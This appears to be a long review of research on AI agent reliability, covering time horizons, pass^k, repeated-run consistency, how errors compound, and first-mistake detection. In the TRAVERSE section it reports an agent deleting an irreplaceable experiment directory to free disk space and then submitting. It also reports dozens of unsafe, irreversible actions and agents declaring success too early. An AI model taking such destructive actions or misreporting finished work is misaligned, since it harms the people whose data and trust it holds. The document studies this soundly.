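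To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Fithian and Nguyen repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their methods did better than the standard approach on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizon estimates for those models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

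The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models, so the refit changes the estimated horizons of models from 2023 and 2024 more than that of a model like Opus 4.6. The exponential trend also remains, since neither METR's calculation nor the new one uses release dates to estimate horizons.

Fithian and Nguyen also found that a model's repeated runs on the same task give less information than the same number of independent runs would. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs on one task therefore give much less information than one run on each of six tasks, and adding more runs per task would do little to narrow METR's intervals.

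The fuller method also gives each model an ability score, based only on its performance across the whole suite and not converted into hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than the horizons from the same refit do. METR's chart may therefore be better described as a measure of general skill at METR's tasks, with hours as labels on the axis. That makes it more trustworthy as a record of progress but less trustworthy as a prediction that a given model will complete half of all tasks of a given length.

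The analysis ends with the January suite, but the same question applies to the tasks METR has since added. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length between 30 and 200 hours. If there is another flat stretch, as Cotra's argument about divisible projects would suggest, a small improvement could extend a model's horizon from one week to several. If difficulty rises more steeply, the chart could appear to stall while models continue to improve. Fithian and Nguyen's method could detect either pattern, but it requires reliable human times, which are scarcest for long tasks.

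### Which conclusions survive

Growth remained rapid in every one of these tests, so it does not depend on the penalty that METR removed, the shape of the curve, or treating human times as exact. Kwa and colleagues also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. The horizon doubled in about 70 days there, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Finding exponential growth on both sets of tasks is strong evidence that METR's choice of tasks did not create the trend, but the twofold difference in pace is a reason not to assume that 3.6 months, or any other single doubling time, applies generally.

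Large differences between models also hold up. No plausible correction would bring GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes near that of Opus 4.6. Comparisons between neighbouring models are less certain. Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice that of Opus 4.5 on the full suite, but on private tasks their horizons are roughly seven and five hours. Such a lead can be meaningful even if the intervals overlap, because both models faced the same tasks and their estimates share many of the same errors. The lead is more convincing if it persists when METR leaves out a few tasks.

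The exact number of hours is the least reliable part of a time-horizon estimate. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's logistic fit to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, but treats the curve as a convenient summary, not an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down. A different formula, in which success decays exponentially with human time, ranked the models much the same way and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The horizons depend on which people, puzzles and attempts are in the data.

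METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. On tasks that involve understanding video, how long a task takes humans barely predicted whether models would succeed. For someone deciding whether to delegate a four-hour programming job, a model's success rate on four-hour programming tasks is more useful than its 50% horizon. Fithian and Nguyen plot predicted success rates for this purpose, at fixed task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

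## Whether a model succeeds every time

METR's curves come from success rates averaged over many runs and tasks, and an average doesn't show how often an agent would succeed if someone gave it the same job every day. For that, evaluators use pass^k (all k runs succeed), the strict counterpart of pass@k (at least one does). If each run at a task succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent of one another, then

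$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k and pass^k both equal p for a single run. As k grows, pass@k rises toward 100% and pass^k falls toward zero. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight runs, but has only a 17% chance of succeeding in all eight.

### What an average leaves out

The 17% applies to a set of tasks only if every task in it has the same 80% success rate. If an agent instead always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half, its average is still 80%. But its chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row is 51%, the average of 100% and 1.7%.

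| How an 80% average arises | At least one success in eight runs | Eight successes in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | over 99.99% | 17% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 60% of the time | 99.97% | 51% |
| Four-fifths of the tasks always succeed, one-fifth never do | 80% | 80% |

These rows show the two extremes and one case in between, so the average alone tells a reader only that pass^8 lies between 17% and 80%. The agent in the bottom row is the easiest to work with, provided its user can find out which tasks not to give it. The agent in the top row may fail any task on any day, so its user needs a way to catch failures.

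Real agents fall between these cases. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, it would complete about 34% of all the tasks six times in a row. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would do so on less than 2% of them.

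"Every time" here means in all of a few runs. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six of six runs, so GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of its "always" tasks if METR ran more trials.

Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single try but only 25% eight times in a row. If the model had had the same 61% chance on every task, the second figure would have been 2%. The paper labels the 25% "pass@8", a common mistake, because pass@8 measures success in at least one of eight tries.

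The formulas also require runs to be independent, which they aren't if, say, a website they all rely on goes down for an afternoon. Khanal and colleagues checked the p^k formula against repeated runs by ten open-source models and found systematic departures. It is therefore better to measure how often an agent succeeds eight times in a row by running it at least eight times on each task than by just raising its average success rate to the eighth power.

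### Testing more than repetition

Outside a test, the job also changes a little from day to day. Someone rewords the request, a database returns its columns in a different order, or an online service stops responding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. It divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics.

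| Dimension | What the researchers do | What they calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times under the same conditions | How far the runs agree in outcome, in the kinds of action taken, in the order of those actions, and in cost and time |
| Robustness | Make tools fail, change data formats, or reword the instructions | Success rate under each change, divided by the normal success rate and capped at 1 |
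| Predictability | Ask the agent, once it has finished, how confident it is | How well its confidence matches its success rate, how often it is more confident in a success than in a failure, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules, such as a wrong refund | The share of tasks with no violation, and how serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues measure agreement in outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over the five runs. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome was the same each time. For robustness to rewording, they divide the agent's success rate on reworded tasks by its normal success rate, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

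The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

The version published at a machine-learning conference this year covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and other 2024 models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It also corrects a mistake in the outcome calculation, so it is the better version to use. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys.

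Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models' confidence matched their success rates better, and they broke fewer rules. But agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Surprisingly, most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. On GAIA, some of the most recent models had become worse at telling their successes from their failures.

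Part of the lag comes from how the paper measures consistency. If an agent never solves a certain task and its successor solves it in three runs out of five, the successor is more useful, but the outcome consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. The chance of five successes in a row rises from zero to 8%. The consistency score also falls when an agent reaches the right result by different routes, which matters much more to an auditor than to someone who only wants the result. The study therefore supports the claim that agents remain sensitive to wording and poor at recognising their own failures better than it supports the claim that finished work has become no more dependable.

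Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because an agent that fails on a known set of tasks is safer to use than an equally accurate one that fails at random. They accept that separate measures would be pointless for a model capable enough never to fail. They also agree that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time.

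The study used one scaffold per test collection, and another scaffold could give different results. Where possible, the researchers turned off the randomness in how a model picks its next word. People who leave it on may see less consistency than the paper reports.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Google researchers have since tested newer models in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), though on single questions and without tools. The exam has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

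The team asked each of 18 models every question six times. From those answers it estimated the chance that a model would get all four versions right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of n, the estimate for k correct answers in a row is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain no mistake. With five correct answers out of six, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no mistake, so the estimate is 33%. Putting 5/6 into the p^k formula would give 48%, but that method overestimates on average because the observed rate is partly luck. For each family, the team multiplies the estimates for its four questions.

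| Model | Correct on one try | Correct four times on one question | Correct four times on all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

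The top five models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. Small leads on a single try become large under the stricter rule. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try (first column) and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries must be right (last column).

Even so, 86% is higher than we would expect from the single-try scores. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance on every question, it would get all 16 tries right only 70% of the time. It actually does so 92% of the time because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Allowing it four tries at a question instead of one raises its score by only a tenth of a point. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model missed all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

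However, when one of the top 12 models made any mistakes in a family of questions, they were usually confined to one of the four versions. A model that answers one version correctly may therefore still fail on another, and a user who tests only one version won't discover that failure.

How long a model reasons before answering also affects its consistency. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra still gets 95% right on one try, but its 16-answer score drops from 92% to 74%. A company that picks the cheap setting based on single-try scores could lose more consistency than it expects.

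The 86% isn't a reliable guide to performance on long tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which is a minor problem when an agent is repairing a program but a serious one when it works by looking at a screen. An agent may also notice a mistake later, for instance when a test fails. But a long task gives it many more chances to make mistakes, and success rates fall as tasks get longer.

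The result about variants carries over best, because Rabanser and colleagues found the same sensitivity to wording in agents. Ten correct runs on last month's accounts are weaker evidence than they seem that an agent will get next month's right.

Newer models are more consistent on these short questions. The 16-answer score rose from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Fable 5.2. Rabanser and colleagues' published results stop at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so they can't show whether agents have improved in the same way.

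### A perfect record on one long task

The best evidence that agents can succeed consistently at long tasks comes from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. Two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run that finished, even though the institute had not planted a way in.

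*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 counted runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026), so leaving it out is reasonable. Counting it as a failure would still give GPT-6 Astra a 92% success rate.

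The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three advantages: the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model, or how often it would succeed against a company that was defending itself.

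These results do count against the idea that long tasks always make agents erratic. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours (the agent's working time, not task length), which left plenty of time for something to go wrong. In February, by contrast, Opus 4.6 was reliable on only four of METR's 19 longest software tasks.

Twelve successes are still a small number, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 99% would take about 300 runs without a failure, which would cost around $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 a run. All 12 runs also attacked the same network from the same starting point, so they test only whether the model can repeat one task. It might do equally well on a differently built network, but that would need a separate test.

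Cost and time varied more than the outcome. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, both roughly a third of the median. On Rabanser and colleagues' measures, the model would score a perfect 1 for consistency of outcome and noticeably less for consistency of resource use. GPT-5.6 Sol would also score 1 for consistency of outcome, because it failed every time.

### How consistent experts are

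Almost nobody has measured how often human experts succeed, especially on long tasks, so people who ask for an agent that succeeds every time seldom have an expert success rate to compare it with.

Kelly and colleagues come closest, though their questions were short and their volunteers were not specialists. Four people each answered every original question once, without a calculator or other tools. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four got right. On the questions in the final test, 91% of the volunteers' answers were correct, and all four people were right on 86 of the 136 originals (63%). Because of the dropped questions, both figures somewhat overstate how well people do. The 63% measures agreement between different people. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether one person would give the same answer four times.

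METR's human data also don't show whether an expert who succeeded at a task once could do it again. They do show that experts failed about half their attempts at the longer tasks, some perhaps because they lacked an incentive to persist.

Long tasks are also harder to repeat with the same expert than with an agent. An agent can start each run from scratch, but a person who has spent a day finding a bug will remember where it was. Researchers would need several versions of the task, equally hard but different enough that solving one doesn't help with the next. If ten experts each did four versions of an eight-hour task, it would take 320 hours, more than a tenth of the total human time spent on tasks for METR's original paper.

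## How mistakes build up during a long run

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds in 0.99 to the power 100, or 37%, of its runs. Real agents sometimes catch a mistake and go back to fix it. If this agent repairs half of its mistakes, only one step in 200 does lasting damage, and it succeeds 61% of the time. For n steps, a chance e of a mistake at each step, and a share r of mistakes that the agent repairs, the formula is

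$$\text{success} = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

| Mistakes the agent repairs | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a mistake on one step in 100 and repairs 99% of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a mistake on one step in 10,000 and repairs none. On long tasks, catching and repairing mistakes therefore matters as much as avoiding them. But this calculation rests on three assumptions that can all fail in real runs: that all steps are equally hard, that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely, and that every unrepaired mistake makes the task fail.

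### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's results. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, replaced steps with minutes of human time and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each one. Success then declines with task length as a radioactive sample decays:

$$\text{success} = 2^{-t/T}$$

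Here t is the task length and T is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's model is easy to test because it has only one free parameter. It predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, so an agent with a half-life of 12 hours should have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. When Ord wrote, the best AI model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the prediction was close enough given the noise in the data. The prediction has been less accurate since then. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes.

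| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, half-life model | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | about 1.2 hours |

Even without the failures on trivial tasks that flatten Opus 4.6's curve, its 80% horizon would be only a little over two hours.

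### Falling failure rates or uneven tasks

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use for risks that change over time. It adds one number, κ, to the half-life formula:

$$\text{success} = 2^{-(t/T)^{\kappa}}$$

The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9. A κ of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours give an 80% horizon of 1.8 hours, much closer to what METR measured. Because of this, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

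An agent might well become less likely to fail as a task goes on, since many failures could come from misunderstanding the task at the start. People seem to follow this pattern more strongly, with a κ of 0.37 (a value below 1 means the failure rate falls over time). METR's human experts succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. On 12-hour tasks they still succeeded more than 20% of the time, far more often than a constant failure rate would predict. Hamilton takes the low κ as a sign that people are better at correcting their errors.

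But the same curve can arise even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on. For example, an agent could fail at a constant rate during each task, with a half-life of two hours on the hard half of a test suite and 528 hours on the easy half. Its average success rate on 12-hour tasks would be 50%, so its 50% horizon would be 12 hours. Its 80% horizon would be only about an hour and a half, because it would soon start to fail the hard tasks. At greater lengths, nearly all its successes would be on easy tasks, so its failure rate would appear to drop even though it stayed constant during every run.

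Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and also pointed out that the human curve averages people of different ability. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, if that rate differs between tasks. The curves for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 meet that condition, but they could also come from agents that become more likely to fail as a task goes on.

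Repeated runs help separate these explanations. If each task has its own failure rate that stays constant throughout the run, four successes in a row at one task are as likely as one success at a task four times as long with the same failure rate. The 50% horizon for four straight successes should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for four straight successes was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Taken at face value, this result means agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the reverse of Ord's revised conclusion.

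The choice of curve matters most to people who need very high reliability. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, each doing better on seven of 14 models, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb near a 50% success rate, but employers can't use it or either curve to identify tasks an agent will complete 99 times out of 100.

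### When the same steps become harder

Even the argument from repeated runs depends on the first hour of an eight-hour task being as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on two small open models, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next calculation. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, with the same numbers.

The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. Most of Qwen3-8B's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and having to produce more answers made little difference. The longer lists accounted for about half of gpt-oss-20b's drop.

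A long run is therefore more than a string of short ones, and an error rate measured on short tasks can be too low for long ones. The effect may be a different size in frontier agents, because the models tested were small and the task was artificial. An agent repairing a program also gets test results as it works, which these models did not.

A model's own mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models the full plan and all the facts for a long, simple job. At each turn, the model had to look up the numbers assigned to certain words and add them to a running total. Accuracy fell as the job went on. The team then altered the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors, and found that models made more mistakes when that record contained more, an effect known as self-conditioning.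 Larger models still showed the effect. Models that reason before answering largely avoided it and could carry out many more steps. However, Zhao's two models also reason before answering, so reasoning doesn't prevent every problem that comes with longer runs.

### Ten open models on short and long tasks

Khanal and colleagues studied the effect of task length in more realistic work. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and collected 23,392 runs. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes and the longest two hours or more.

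| Estimated human time | Average success, ten models | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 84.8% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 79.8% |

Success fell by 24 percentage points overall, but all of the drop came before the two-hour mark. This is hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate per human minute. If the rate were constant, DeepSeek V3's 92.9% success rate on the shortest tasks would imply a half-life of at most 47 minutes and a success rate of at most 17% on two-hour tasks, but it completed almost 80% of them.

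Khanal and colleagues reach a different conclusion, that success declines faster than it would if mistakes were independent. In their calculation for Qwen3 30B, they treat a long task as four short ones. The model's 75.8% success rate on short tasks would then give a 33% success rate on long ones, but it achieved only 22%. However, the long tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and counting each as six short tasks gives a prediction of 19%, below the actual rate. The conclusion therefore depends on how many short tasks make up a long one, and the study gives no firm way to decide that.

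How long a task takes a person was also a poor predictor of how many chances an agent had to make a mistake. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. With partial credit for unfinished work, software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

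Some failures on long tasks happened too early to be caused by a slow build-up of mistakes. The model GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks, and 25% on the longest, before completing the first part of the work. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that one error leads to another. A simpler explanation is that the longest tasks are harder from the beginning.

The paper also tested a scaffold with a memory, a notepad whose contents the model saw again at every turn. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, it did not improve any model's score. The paper counts six models as worse off and four as unaffected, but it treats a drop of 0.03 as harm for one model and as no effect for another. Scores clearly fell for Kimi K2.5 and Mistral 24B, by 0.14 and 0.13. Writing notes used up steps, and the growing notepad took up room in the model's input.

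This is decent evidence against relying on a simple notepad, but it has little bearing on the scaffold Anthropic built for coding sessions of several hours, which uses notes to carry work from one session to the next. Khanal and colleagues capped the input for each run at 120,000 tokens, so their agents had less room and less need for notes.

The paper claims that the best models "melt down" most often, in up to 19% of runs on the longest tasks. It counts a meltdown when the variety of tools an agent uses jumps. At the paper's threshold, using four different tools within five calls can be enough, while an agent stuck repeating one call would not be flagged. The measure may therefore be picking up versatile agents as well as confused ones.

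Stronger models than these ten already existed when the study appeared in April 2026. The ten range from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that succeeded on a quarter of the shortest tasks, to large open models such as Kimi K2.5. The best three lost only 11 to 14 points between the shortest and longest tasks, so stronger models may well decline less steeply.

### Finding the first mistake

Success rates don't show where a run went wrong, so someone has to read the run to find out. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs step by step in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* and released a large part of them as a test set called TRAVERSE. The runs include 1,851 at a computer terminal (averaging 33 steps), 565 on software repairs (28 steps) and 102 on biological data analysis (10 steps). The longest run has 200 steps. The software and terminal runs come from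 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the error rates may be out of date.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to a thought or action rather than just reading a file, the decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

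In an invented example, an agent has to repair a program that reads dates. It makes its first mistake at step 6, when it assumes without checking that every file puts the month first. At step 11 it rewrites the program to match, and the paper calls a mistake that follows from an earlier one a cascade. At step 15 a European file produces an error, and the agent decides that the file is damaged. At step 30 it runs the remaining tests, sees them pass and submits. This last step looks fine because running the tests was sensible, but the program is still wrong.

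Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it goes on to solve the task. The totals below follow from their figures.

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Run has an identifiable first mistake | 343 | about 780 |
| Run has no identifiable first mistake | about 810 | 588 |

Agents recovered from about 30% of first mistakes. Of all failed runs, 588 (43%) had no identifiable first mistake. In those runs, several weak decisions added up to failure, but no single one was decisive.

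Recovery depended heavily on the kind of work. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to the feedback in software work, where tests expose faults and confirm repairs. Within each kind of work, agents that acknowledged a mistake recovered about as often as those that never did, with a difference of at most two percentage points. If this holds for newer agents, better tests would help more than instructions to reflect.

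### Errors that follow errors

In software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Of the three assumptions behind the 37% figure, independence between steps fails most clearly.

The jump doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next. Weak models on hard tasks make many mistakes, so their runs supply a large share of the steps that follow a mistake. Such differences between runs could produce the whole jump, just as mixing tasks of different difficulty can make a constant failure rate seem to fall. To measure how much of the jump is causal, researchers would have to plant mistakes in otherwise identical runs.

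After a wrong step in a software run, an agent's next step is right 60% of the time. But a correct step doesn't undo the earlier mistake, and an agent can work competently for hours from a false assumption. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so reading only the end of a run is a poor way to check it.

The researchers used language models to sort 6,967 mistakes into types. The models labeled each mistake as starting a new problem or following from an earlier one.

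| Kind of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Share that started a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid or repeated command | 45% | 35% |
| Planning, such as a strategy that cannot work | 24% | 46% |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 11% | 69% |
| Tools and environment, such as a missing installation | 7% | 75% |
| Self-monitoring, such as sticking with a failing approach | 4% | 19% |
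| Ending the run, such as declaring success too early | 3% | 62% |
| Checking, such as testing the wrong thing | 3% | 43% |

Bad commands are the most visible mistakes, but most result from earlier ones. Planning and reasoning account for 46% of first mistakes, and actions for 24%. Someone debugging an agent should therefore look at what came before the first error message, especially the assumptions behind the agent's approach. The most common single fault was a strategy that could not have worked. Memory failures made up only 1% of all mistakes, which may be another reason the notepad in Khanal and colleagues' study helped so little.

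Setup problems cluster in the first third of a run, while bad checks and premature claims of success appear mostly in the last third. The share of mistakes that start a new problem falls from 58% in the first third to 39% in the last. These broad patterns are more trustworthy than the finer categories, because two judge models agreed more closely on a mistake's family (kappa 0.66) than on its exact type (kappa 0.30).

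### Why automated judges miss it

If a model could reliably find the first mistake, a company could stop a bad run early instead of paying a person to read 200 steps. Rahman and colleagues tested how well six models could find it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, identifying the exact step in 26.8% of failed runs. GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, with 32.3%, and reached 63.2% on the much shorter science runs.

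As a judge, GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in 49% of failed software runs, more than double the share in which it picked the exact step. A false assumption usually looks reasonable when the agent makes it and causes visible errors only later, so a judge has to connect an error message with a decision many steps earlier. Longer runs also give the judge more steps to choose from. But the science runs involve a different kind of work from the software runs, so length may not explain the whole difference in the judges' scores.

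Deciding whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but the judges had opposite biases. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the faulty software runs. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of them, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistakes. Switching judges could therefore sharply change a company's reported failure rate even if its agents stayed the same.

Training helped more than model size. The team trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on the human labels and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by Opus 4.6. On software repairs the gain was slight, 78.0% compared with 76.8% for the best single agent. The team has not yet shown that Scout can rescue a bad run halfway through, which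 is harder than picking a good run after all the attempts have finished.

### One run from a full disk to submission

Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to build a software project. Partway through, it got an error saying the disk was full. To free space, the agent cleared the largest directory it could find. It then finished the job and submitted it, and the automatic test scored the task as solved.

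The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. Each step had made sense on its own, since the disk was full and clearing a large directory was a quick way to free space. The mistake was deleting the files without checking what they were. Nothing later in the run could have revealed it, because the project didn't depend on those files and the test covered only the project.

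Harmful actions were rare in these runs but hard to spot. A keyword search and a judge model found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Human annotators had marked 54% of them as correct steps, because their job was to find decisions that led away from a solution. One judge model found irreversible destruction in three of the roughly 1,150 solved runs (0.3%), and another found it in 14 (1.2%). Either rate is high enough that a company running thousands of agents a day would want backups.

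### Seven frontier models on research tasks

Most runs in TRAVERSE have a right answer, but in research an agent can keep improving its work until time runs out. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models 36 tasks of this kind, such as speeding up a program or training a better model, with two to 12 hours for each. The agents started from a working but weak solution. A program scored each result between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the starting point and with an expert's solution.

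Each model attempted each task three times, and results varied a lot between runs. The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in average score but by only 0.122 in best-of-three score. Weaker models could often reach a good solution, but not reliably. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score (0.739) and the highest best-of-three score (0.790).

All seven agents scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on a measure of how reliably their changes ran and gave correct results. They differed more in how quickly they found a good direction, where scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, and in whether they kept their gains. Opus 4.7 ended its runs with 98% of the best score it had reached. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often found a good solution and then made it worse, ending with only 80% of its best score. Saving the best version so far would prevent much of that loss without requiring a better model.

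Li and colleagues also tested whether a long history helps or hurts. Around the middle of a run, they wiped the agent's memory and notes but kept its current solution, then compared the next version it produced with one from an agent that had kept everything. Six of the seven models did better with their memory intact, by 0.04 to 0.15. A long history can therefore help an agent because it records which ideas have already failed, even if it also preserves some false conclusions.

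False conclusions could also carry over from one task to another. Opus 4.7 stored earlier results for reuse on one task, which worked well, and wrote the tactic down as a lesson. It then applied the lesson to a program that counts the edits needed to turn one word into another. Almost every input was new, so storing results only added work. The agent spent six rounds on this mistaken idea, though its programming in each round may have been competent.

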